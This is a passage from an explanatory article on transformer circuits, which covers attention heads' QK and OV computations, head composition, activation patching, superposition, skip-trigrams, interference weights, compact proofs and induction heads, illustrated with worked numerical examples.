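# Transformer circuits: how attention patterns and value outputs combine to produce behaviour

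## How an attention head works, and what a circuit is

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and scores every word or word fragment that might come next. A transformer circuit is a set of parts inside such a network that together compute one behaviour, such as choosing "themselves" over "itself" after a plural subject. The study of circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out from a trained network's weights what it computes, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

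Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) showed that each head makes two separable computations. One determines which positions the head draws on, and the other determines what it moves from them. They studied toy models of at most two layers, but the split applies to standard attention heads in models of any size because it follows from algebra rather than experiment.

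### From tokens to logits

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix, W_E, then gives each token a vector of d_model numbers, where d_model ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

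Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their output to the stream. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the nonlinear function makes them much harder to analyse with algebra. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their toy models, partly because they had made so little progress in understanding them.

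After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final vector into logits, one for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The final vector is a sum, and multiplying a sum by W_U gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding. Every head and MLP layer therefore contributes separately to each logit, as Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii set out in *Formulation* (2024), their course notes on the mathematics of transformers.

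### The two computations in a head

An attention head has four weight matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, each reduce a residual stream vector from d_model numbers to d_head, typically 64 or 128. The fourth, W_O, expands d_head numbers back to d_model. Below, x_q is the residual stream vector at the position that attends, and x_k is the vector at a position it may attend to. In a model that generates text from left to right, k can be q itself or any earlier position.

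1. It computes a query, W_Q x_q, at the attending position, and a key, W_K x_k, and a value, W_V x_k, at each available position.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by sqrt(d_head). The result is the attention score for that pair of positions.
3. It applies softmax to the scores. This gives the attention pattern: weights A_qk that sum to one for each attending position.
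4. It averages the values with these weights, giving Σ_k A_qk W_V x_k.
5. It multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the residual stream at position q.

The four matrices only ever act in pairs, and grouping them accordingly gives two short formulas:

attention score = x_q^T W_QK x_k / sqrt(d_head), where W_QK = W_Q^T W_K

output at q = Σ_k A_qk W_OV x_k, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The QK circuit is the query-key computation that produces the attention pattern, and the OV circuit is the value-output computation. The first formula doesn't contain W_V or W_O, and the second depends on W_Q and W_K only through the attention weights A_qk. If two positions attend to the same token with the same weight, the head therefore adds the same vector from that token at both positions, regardless of why each one attended to it.

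The combined matrices are too large and slow to multiply to be practical for running a model, but they are better to study because the individual queries and keys are partly arbitrary. In the formula above, multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the inverse of M's transpose would leave every score the same, so only the product W_QK has a definite meaning for the head's behaviour. The same holds for W_O, W_V and their product.

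Both products are d_model by d_model matrices, but their rank (the number of independent directions in a matrix's output) is at most d_head. This is because everything W_OV moves must first fit into a value vector of d_head numbers, and everything W_QK compares must fit into a query and a key of the same length. In most of the toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained, d_model is 768 and d_head is 64, so a head's values depend on at most 64 independent directions of the stream and are unaffected by the remaining 704. Its output likewise lies in a space of at most 64 dimensions. Training fixes these spaces, so they are the same for every input. Two heads can therefore use the same residual stream without affecting each other, provided one does not read from the directions the other writes to.

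Once the attention pattern is fixed, the head's output is linear in its input. The weights A_qk are then constants, so the formula only multiplies vectors by a fixed matrix and adds them up, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of the two outputs. Elhage and colleagues use this in a method they describe as freezing attention patterns. They run the model once and record every pattern, then run it again while forcing each head to use the recorded pattern. In a model with no MLP layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so a researcher can divide them exactly into contributions from each token along each path. The method takes the patterns as given, so it explains what a head moves but not why the head attended where it did.

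### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, and small enough to check by hand. The text so far is "The dogs washed", and the next token ought to be "themselves". Suppose that the residual stream has four coordinates and that earlier layers have filled in three of them. The first is 1 at a noun. The second is 1 at a verb. The third is 1 at a plural noun and −1 at a singular one. The fourth is still empty. The three positions then hold:

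- "The": (0, 0, 0, 0)
- "dogs": (1, 0, 1, 0)
- "washed": (0, 1, 0, 0)

The head in this example has d_head = 1. Its query is three times the verb coordinate, its key is the noun coordinate, its value is the plural coordinate, and W_O writes the result to the empty fourth coordinate. W_QK therefore has a single nonzero entry, a 3 that pairs "verb" on the query side with "noun" on the key side. W_OV also has a single nonzero entry, a 1 that maps the plural coordinate to the fourth.

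At "washed", the score for "dogs" is 3, and the scores for "The" and "washed" itself are 0. Since e^3 is about 20.1 and e^0 is 1, "dogs" gets a weight of 20.1 / 22.1, or about 0.91, and the other two get about 0.045 each. Only "dogs" has a nonzero value, so the head writes 0.91 times the plural signal at the verb. A later layer, or the unembedding, can use that signal to raise the logit of "themselves".

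If we set the third coordinate of "dogs" to −1, as for the singular "dog", only the value changes. The key depends only on the noun coordinate, so the scores stay at 3, 0, 0 and the weights at 0.91, 0.045, 0.045. The output becomes −0.91. A plot of the attention pattern would look the same in both cases, but the head now pushes towards the opposite pronoun.

If we then restore the plural and change only the key, by setting the noun coordinate of "dogs" to 0, all three scores become 0. Each position gets a weight of one third, so the output falls to 0.33. The OV circuit has not changed, so "dogs" still contributes the same plural signal per unit of attention. If the noun marker were on "The" instead, 0.91 of the attention would go to a token that contributes nothing to the output, and the output would be 0.045.

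Trained models contain heads roughly like this. In models slightly larger than their toy models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model pick pronouns and conjugate verbs.

### How heads combine

A head in the second attention layer, head 2, reads a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output. If the first layer has a single head, head 1, the stream at position p becomes x_p + Σ_j A1_pj W_OV1 x_j. Substituting this into the formulas for head 2 gives the original terms plus new terms containing products of the two heads' matrices. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, according to which input of head 2 receives head 1's output.

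| Kind | Head 1's output feeds | Matrix product | Effect on head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | the queries | W_OV1^T W_QK2 | changes where it attends |
| K-composition | the keys | W_QK2 W_OV1 | changes where it attends |
| V-composition | the values | W_OV2 W_OV1 | changes what it moves |

The products also let us look for composition in the weights, without running the model. If head 1 writes to directions that head 2 does not read, the relevant product is close to zero. Elhage and colleagues therefore divided the product's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the norms of the two matrices, then subtracted the value that random matrices of the same shape would give.

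V-composition has a tidy form. Head 2 moves what head 1 wrote, so the new term in its output is

Σ_k A2_qk Σ_j A1_kj W_OV2 W_OV1 x_j = Σ_j (A2·A1)_qj W_OV2 W_OV1 x_j

When a second head's values read the output of a first head, their combined contribution has the same form as a single head's output. Its attention pattern is the matrix product A2·A1, whose weights again sum to one for each attending position, and its value-output matrix is W_OV2 W_OV1. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. If one head attends to the start of the previous clause and the other to the subject of a clause, together they can retrieve information about a subject further away than either could reach alone.

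Q- and K-composition cannot be reduced in this way to a fixed matrix applied to head 1's input, because their terms are added to head 2's attention scores before the softmax. The softmax then normalizes each position's total score against the totals for all other positions, so the added terms change head 2's attention pattern. This makes Q- and K-composition more expressive. With K-composition, a head can attend to a token based on what came before it, and induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, rely on this.

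GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 ordinary heads (12 layers of 12) but 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers, each of which can form a virtual head. Elhage and colleagues tested how much virtual heads contribute to the predictions of a two-layer toy model. They froze all the attention patterns and measured the model's prediction error with only the direct path from embedding to unembedding, then with paths through one head added, and then with paths through two. Adding the paths through two heads reduced the error very little. They suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models. Because the attention patterns were frozen, the test did not measure the effect of Q- or K-composition.

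### Complications in real models

The softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so raising one position's score lowers the weights on the others. Suppose that "The" in the invented example also had a noun marker. The scores would be 3, 3 and 0, and the weights about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Attention to "dogs" would fall by almost half, although nothing about "dogs" had changed. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves the weights unchanged. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores at the same attending position, and an explanation of why a head attended to one token must also explain why it did not attend to the rest.

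Layer normalisation is a further difficulty. Before a layer reads the residual stream, most transformers subtract the mean of the vector's entries, divide by their standard deviation, and apply learned weights and biases. Everything except the division is a fixed linear step plus a constant, which a researcher can absorb into the neighbouring matrices. The division rescales the whole vector by a number that depends on all of its contents, so the same signal has less effect in a large vector than in a small one. A head's output is therefore strictly linear in the residual stream only if the researcher holds both this scale and the attention pattern fixed. Similarly, the logit contributions of heads and MLP layers are additive only if the researcher holds the scale before the unembedding fixed.

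The formula for the score also leaves out position. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues added position information to the inputs of the queries and keys. Many later language models use rotary position embeddings, which *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes as the default in many of them. These rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. The two rotations partly cancel in the dot product and leave one that depends only on the distance between the tokens, so that the score becomes

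x_q^T W_Q^T R_(k−q) W_K x_k / sqrt(d_head)

where R_(k−q) is the rotation for that distance. In place of a single W_QK the head has a family of such matrices, one for each distance. The rotation turns different pairs of coordinates at different speeds. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring positions sharply, while slow pairs hardly change over short distances and so suit comparisons of meaning. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* cites work that found this division of labour in Google's Gemma-7B, where the high frequencies served positional heads and the low frequencies carried semantic information.

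Rotary embeddings do not change the OV circuit, so a token contributes the same vector per unit of attention at any distance. In *RoVE*, García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) rotated the values too, which turns W_OV into W_O R_(k−q) W_V. In a GPT-2-style model of 354 million parameters, the change raised the score on a set of few-shot tasks from 0.166 to 0.186 and slightly improved next-token prediction. They report that DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese large language model, uses the same operation for engineering reasons. A head in such a model still has separate QK and OV computations, but its OV matrix varies with the relative position of the two tokens.

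### What a circuit is

The idea of a circuit is older than its use on transformers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In* for InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features, such as "curve" or "wheel", and the weights that connect them. For example, a neuron that detects cars has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part, so a researcher can read from the weights how the network combines windows and wheels to detect a car. The group also set the weights of curve detectors by hand, following their account of the circuit, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. They regarded claims about circuits as falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens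 when its weights change.

Transformer attention heads have no close counterpart in image networks of that type, and a single weight in a head means little by itself. Researchers therefore often use whole heads or MLP layers as the nodes of a circuit, while others use neurons, features or pieces of weight matrices. They also disagree on how small a circuit must be. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the aim as finding minimal subnetworks responsible for a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that in much of the literature, researchers test only whether a set of components is sufficient and don't claim that it is the smallest. It is safer to assume this looser meaning when reading about a published circuit. "Circuit" also has a narrower meaning in "QK circuit" and "OV circuit",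 which are computations inside a single head.

### Finding and testing circuits

Reading weights directly becomes impractical in large models, so most evidence for circuits comes from interventions. The simplest is ablation, in which the researcher removes a component's contribution while the model runs and observes how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the contribution to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Mean ablation is usually better, because zero has no special meaning inside a network and may be a value that later layers never receive.

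Ablating a head can damage the completion of "The Colosseum is in" either because the head handles the landmark or because it handles English sentences in general, and ablation does not distinguish the two. Activation patching can isolate the head's role in handling the landmark. In the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, the researcher picks two prompts that differ in a single respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the second prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the first prompt with one activation overwritten by its saved counterpart. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Patching components that respond equally to both prompts, such as any that handle English grammar, does not shift the logits. Path patching applies the same method to a chosen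 path between components.

Noising patches activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to test whether a component is necessary, while denoising patches from a clean prompt into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that needs both words raises the logit of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words, denoising the neuron restores the behaviour. Denoising the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing, so an experimenter who used only denoising would miss the head.

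Redundancy causes the reverse problem. Some models contain backup heads, which do little in normal operation but take over when another head fails, so noising the main head understates its importance. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, though the remaining 30 per cent is usually enough to notice. Details of method can also alter the conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, that using a different metric or corrupting the prompt differently could lead to different interpretations of the same model.

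### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Real models rarely give each property its own coordinate of the residual stream, as the invented example did. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents something a person can describe, and that direction usually combines many coordinates. An individual neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs.

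One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but it can fit vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Olah and colleagues saw an apparent case in the layer after InceptionV1's car detector, where the network spread the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. The interference is small as long as few features are active at once. A single number can even hold two features that seldom occur together, with one counted as positive and the other as negative. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a nonlinear readout which discards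 negative inputs can then recover both almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. An attention head's queries, keys and values are linear readouts of the (normalised) stream, so they take in whatever interference it contains.

To find features in superposition, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, separate network that rewrites an activation x as

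x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

where b is a constant vector, the d_i are directions from a large learned dictionary, and the f_i are the strengths of the features. The training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the use of many features at once, so that only a few of the f_i differ from zero for any given input. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

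Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders can split one feature of the network into several, and that a feature that fits its label well need not play any part in the network's computation. They also cite a 2026 control experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Researchers therefore need to test a circuit of such features by intervention, as they would a circuit of heads, changing a feature and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

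## A one-layer model whose predictions can be read from its weights

The simplest transformer that can use more than the current token has one attention layer and no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues trained such a model with 12 heads and multiplied its weights together to produce tables in which each row and each column corresponds to a token in the vocabulary. A researcher can use these tables to work out much of what the model predicts, including some systematic mistakes, without running it. However, the tables are enormous, and later work on another small model found that some of the largest entries in such tables do nothing useful.

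### Splitting the logits into paths

Let t_q stand for the token at position q, written as a vector with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. After the attention layer, the residual stream at q is W_E t_q plus each head's output, Σ_k A^h_qk W_OV^h W_E t_k. Multiplying this sum by the unembedding matrix gives

logits at q = W_U W_E t_q + Σ_h Σ_k A^h_qk (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_k

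Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term follows one route from an input token to the logits. For all positions at once, they write it as

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The matrix to the left of ⊗ mixes positions, and the matrix to its right transforms the vector at each position. Id is the identity matrix, which moves nothing between positions.

The direct term, W_U W_E, depends only on the current token, so it can learn at most bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another. In a model with no attention layer, this term is the whole model. In a one-layer model, it supplies the bigram statistics that the heads don't capture, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

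Each head contributes two tables. The OV table, W_U W_OV W_E, shows how much full attention to a source token would change the logit of each possible next token. The QK table, W_E^T W_QK W_E, divided by sqrt(d_head), gives the attention score between each possible current token and each possible source token. In these models position affects only the QK table, and a few heads chose where to attend mainly by position. One attended to either the current token or the previous one.

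### Skip-trigrams

An entry in the QK table and an entry in the OV table together link three tokens: a source somewhere earlier in the text, the current token, and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram, as in "keep … in mind". If "in" has a high QK score for "keep", and "keep" has a large positive OV entry for "mind", the head raises the logit of "mind" after "in" when "keep" appeared earlier. To find skip-trigrams, they picked a source token and listed its largest entries in both tables.

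Some of the results make sense only with outside knowledge. One skip-trigram, for example, uses an earlier "Israel" to continue "K" with "nes", beginning "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament. But the heads used most of their capacity for copying. When a head attends to a token, it raises the logit of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. The QK table restricts this to places where the copied token could plausibly come next. For example, if "lambda" has already appeared in a text, the model raises its probability after a dollar sign and a backslash, as in the typesetting language LaTeX.

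A less obvious kind of copying arises because the tokenizer usually attaches a space to the start of a word. " Ralph" with its space is one token, but at the start of a paragraph, where the name has no space before it, the tokenizer splits it into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in these cases. At "R", they attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

### Testing for copying with eigenvalues

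An OV table has billions of entries, too many to check by eye, so Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues to summarise whether a head copies. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. For an OV table, v is a weighted combination of tokens. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, if v had positive weights on plural words and negative weights on singular ones, a positive λ would mean that words in each group tend to promote their own group and suppress the other.

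A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex numbers. In the trained model, most heads had mainly positive eigenvalues, and 10 of the 12 counted as copying to a significant degree. Finding the eigenvalues takes little compute, even though the table is 50,000 by 50,000. The products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so they can be calculated from a 64 by 64 matrix instead.

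Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. Eigenvectors need not be at right angles to each other, and when they are nearly parallel the matrix can behave in unexpected ways. Here is an invented OV table for a vocabulary of two tokens:

| Token attended to | Change in logit of A | Change in logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +3 |
| B | −2 | +4 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive. Yet attending to A lowers the logit of A and raises that of B, so the head promotes B whichever token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues describe a matrix with positive eigenvalues as "copying on average". They also checked the diagonal of the table, which holds each token's effect on its own logit, and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. Both measures agreed with the eigenvalues and with their own reading of the tables. This agreement is only partly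 independent evidence, because the eigenvalues always have the same sum as the diagonal.

### Why the model also predicts "keep in bay"

A head stores a relation between three tokens (source, current and next) in two tables that each cover only two of them, and this causes predictable errors. The attention weight depends on the source and current tokens, while the effect on the logits depends on the source and next tokens, so no entry depends on both the current and next tokens. Suppose that a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", and that full attention to "keep" adds 5 to the logit of "mind" and 4 to that of "bay".

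| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| at | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The head correctly raises "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", but it also raises "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at". After "at", it even raises "mind" more than "bay". Changing the numbers can't fix this, because the two rows are always multiples of each other, so if both correct entries are positive, both wrong ones are too. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their models' tables. They suggest that the model probably still benefits overall, though they did not measure how much the errors hurt its predictions.

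Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) uses the term "OV-incoherent" for sets of skip-trigrams that share a source but need different outputs for different current tokens. A single head can't implement such a set without errors, but two heads can. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes how, in a toy model trained on skip-trigrams of this type. Applied to the example above, the method works as follows:

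1. The first head always attends to the current token. It adds 4 to "mind" at "in", and 4 to "bay" at "at".
2. The second head attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, it attends to the current token and subtracts what the first head added.

With "keep" in the text, only the correct word gets the extra 4. Without it, the two heads cancel. The trained toy models were less neatly organized, and each head implemented some of the skip-trigrams.

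This solution also shows a limit of reading the tables one entry at a time. Neither head has an entry linking "keep" to "mind", so a search for large entries would miss a skip-trigram the model has learned. "Keep" works by drawing attention away from another token.

This competition for attention allows a one-layer model to compute functions that no sum of independent skip-trigrams can. Suppose the correct answer after a colon is "yes" for "red square" and "blue circle", and "no" for "red circle" and "blue square". If each word made its own fixed contribution, the total support for "yes" would be the same for the first two phrases as for the last two, because both pairs contain the same four words. Two attention heads can solve the task. The first attends to "blue" if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the shape, raising "yes" for a square and "no" for a circle. The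 second does the same with "red" in place of "blue" and the answers reversed. A researcher can predict this behaviour from the tables alone, but only by considering all the scores in the text together.

### Is the model understood?

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one OV table has around 2.5 billion entries. A model with 12 heads has 25 tables of this size, two for each head (QK and OV) and one for the direct path. Together they have more than 60 billion entries. The model has only about 80 million weights, most of them in the embedding and unembedding matrices.

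Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. They consider the algorithm fully understood, but the tables contain far too much for anyone to keep in mind. Individual entries can also be misleading, since a head may have a zero entry simply because another head already does that job.

The tables have far fewer degrees of freedom than entries. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) explains that in one-layer models like these, a head's full tables are low-rank because its weight matrices are. Training therefore can't set the entries one by one. A change to the weights that improves one entry will alter many others, and some of those may become large without helping the model predict.

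### Large entries that do not help

Such accidental entries are a form of superposition, in which the model packs more connections into its weights than they can store separately. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies these entries in toy models and considers them a central problem for explaining a network as a whole, rather than its response to one prompt. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looks for them in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. It defines interference weights as connections between interpretable parts of a model that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

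Their model has one attention layer with four heads and an MLP layer. To make the MLP layer readable, they trained a transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder. It predicts the MLP's output from its input through 4,096 features. They then multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, which they called "virtual weights". This turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

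They scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that adds to the logit of token j, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activity of the source, p_j is the probability the model gives to token j, and E is the average over the training text. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction error when the researcher removes the weight. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness, because the model does better without it.

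The formula explains how a large weight can be ineffective. If other paths keep p_j close to zero whenever the source is active, even a large contribution to that logit barely changes the prediction. Turner and colleagues found a clear case in the direct path from tokens to logits. The largest weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", and the little effect it has is harmful. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size brings up sensible upper-case endings, including the "E" that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE". This path doesn't involve the MLP or the transcoder, so the same problem could also affect the tables of an attention-only model.

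Across the model, a weight's size was a poor guide to its importance. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, so no size cut-off separates the weights that matter from the rest. Sometimes the largest weights were the important ones, as with a feature for Chinese text whose strongest connections led to fragments of Chinese characters. But for a feature for line breaks, the largest inputs came from position in the text and were misleading. The direct path and the attention path carried almost exactly opposite position signals, so their sum was roughly constant.

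Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, from roughly 3.4. Removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07. Yet in a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average. Most of them helped very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43 per cent of all weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 per cent for 99 per cent. But 2.43 per cent is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that better ways of scoring weights won't shrink the list much, and that progress will require describing the model in terms of something other than individual tokens and these features.

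### Proving that a model works

When the task is narrow enough, the tables are simple enough to support a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer, one-head models without MLP layers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

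All the models used the same method. The QK circuit gives higher scores to larger numbers, almost regardless of the current token, and the OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to. The score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the number, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49. Full attention to a number puts its logit about 22 above the average of the others. Given 50, 49 and two small numbers, the head puts about 77 per cent of its attention on 50 and 23 per cent on 49, so the logit of 50 is roughly 12 higher than that of 49. If the list is 50, 49, 49, 49, the three copies of 49 together get nearly half of the attention, and the lead shrinks to about 1.5. The model would get this list wrong if 50 received less than 3 times as much attention as each 49.

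The aim of Gross and colleagues was to turn this account into a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy over all inputs, using less computation than testing every one. Whatever the account leaves unexplained, the proof must assume to take its worst possible value. They devised 102 proof strategies, which use the account to different degrees. These are the average results for three of them:

| Proof | What it relies on | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
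|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing; it runs the model on every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | the split into QK, OV and direct paths | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | also the regular rise in scores with larger numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force. It uses the fact that the softmax averages over sources. If the model is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on the more varied lists built from the same numbers. The saving grows with the length of the list. For models that pick the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, the same strategy proved accuracy of at least 94.1, 91.4 and 88.4 per cent respectively, in under two minutes. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3.

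The guarantees can also be used to grade an explanation. Some of the shorter proofs replace the QK table with a single pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the attended number. The closer a model's real table was to that pattern, the better the guarantee tended to be. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports the same trend in later proofs for transformers trained on modular addition and other group operations, where more detailed explanations gave better bounds.

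Small errors are the main obstacle to shorter proofs. The QK table is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the errors were small and in practice did not build up. But the researchers had no short argument for why, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee useless. They also had to multiply out the OV circuit's whole table to confirm that it copies, because they found no method that took less computation. That is easy with 64 tokens, but a table for 50,000 tokens has about 600,000 times as many entries.

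## Induction: two heads that continue a repeated sequence

A one-layer model copies earlier tokens to places where its training data makes them likely. A model with a second attention layer can instead use what followed the same token earlier in the text. If "urs" followed "D" at the start of a story about the Dursley family, the model can predict "urs" when it next reaches "D", even if the name never occurred in training.

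In two-layer models without MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues found heads that continue [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever tokens A and B are. They named these induction heads. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, which sits in an earlier layer and attends to the token just before the current one.

### The algorithm, token by token

Suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". The name has appeared once, and the current token is a second "D".

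1. When the model processed the first "urs", the previous-token head attended to the "D" before it and wrote a copy of "D" into the residual stream. The stream at "urs" therefore holds both tokens, in different directions.
2. At the second "D", the induction head computes a query from the embedding of "D".
3. The induction head's W_K reads the directions that the previous-token head wrote to. The key at "urs" therefore represents "D", which matches the query and gives "urs" a high attention score.
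4. Its W_V reads the directions of the ordinary embedding, so the value at "urs" represents "urs". The OV circuit copies it, raising the logit of "urs".

Once the text reaches the second "urs", the same steps lead to "ley", so the two heads can continue a repeated passage of any length.

Step 3 is an example of K-composition, since the first head's output feeds the second head's keys. Let t_q be the current token and t_k the token at a position the induction head may attend to. If the previous-token head attends only to position k−1, the stream at k after the first layer is W_E t_k + W_OV1 W_E t_(k−1), ignoring other heads. Substituting this into the induction head's attention score adds the term

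t_q^T (W_E^T W_QK2 W_OV1 W_E) t_(k−1) / sqrt(d_head)

The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For induction, its diagonal entries need to be large, so that the score is high when the token before position k is the same as the current token. The attended token, t_k, doesn't appear in this term and matters only in the OV circuit.

### Why one layer is not enough

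In a one-layer model, the score depends only on the current token, the attended token and their positions. Consider two texts that have "urs" in the same place, once after "D" and once after "n". At a later "D", a one-layer head gives "urs" the same score in both texts, because its key has no information about the token before it. The head can learn that "urs" often follows "D" in general, but its score can't depend on whether "urs" followed "D" in this text. The one-layer model's copying of " Ralph" after "R" resembles induction, but it works only for words whose spelling the model has learned.

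A different two-layer circuit can produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of it in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream. In this circuit, an earlier head at the second "D" attends to the first "D" and copies its position. The induction head's query shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to the token after the first "D". This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output feeds the queries. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied can't use this method because their residual streams contain no position information.

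### When nothing matches

The softmax forces an induction head's attention weights to sum to one even when the current token has never occurred before. If 100 positions all had a score of 0, each would get 1 per cent of the attention, and the head would output a blend of every token so far. Elhage and colleagues found that their induction heads instead have no effect in this case, because they attend to the first token, a special marker at the start of every text.

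In an invented example, the first token always scores 8, a match scores 12 and every other position scores 0. Without a match, the first token gets about 97 per cent of the attention. With one match, the matching position gets about 98 per cent and the first token less than 2. Because the first token's score lies between the other two, that token gets most of the attention only when there is no match.

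An ordinary plot of the attention pattern is misleading here, because it shows strong attention to a token from which the head moves almost no information. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position, A_qk ‖W_V x_k‖. The value vector is small at the token a head attends to when idle, so this value-weighted pattern shows mainly the positions from which the head moves information.

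### Evidence from a two-layer model

To find which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues compared each pair's composition score with that of random matrices. For K-composition the score is

‖W_QK2 W_OV1‖_F / (‖W_QK2‖_F ‖W_OV1‖_F)

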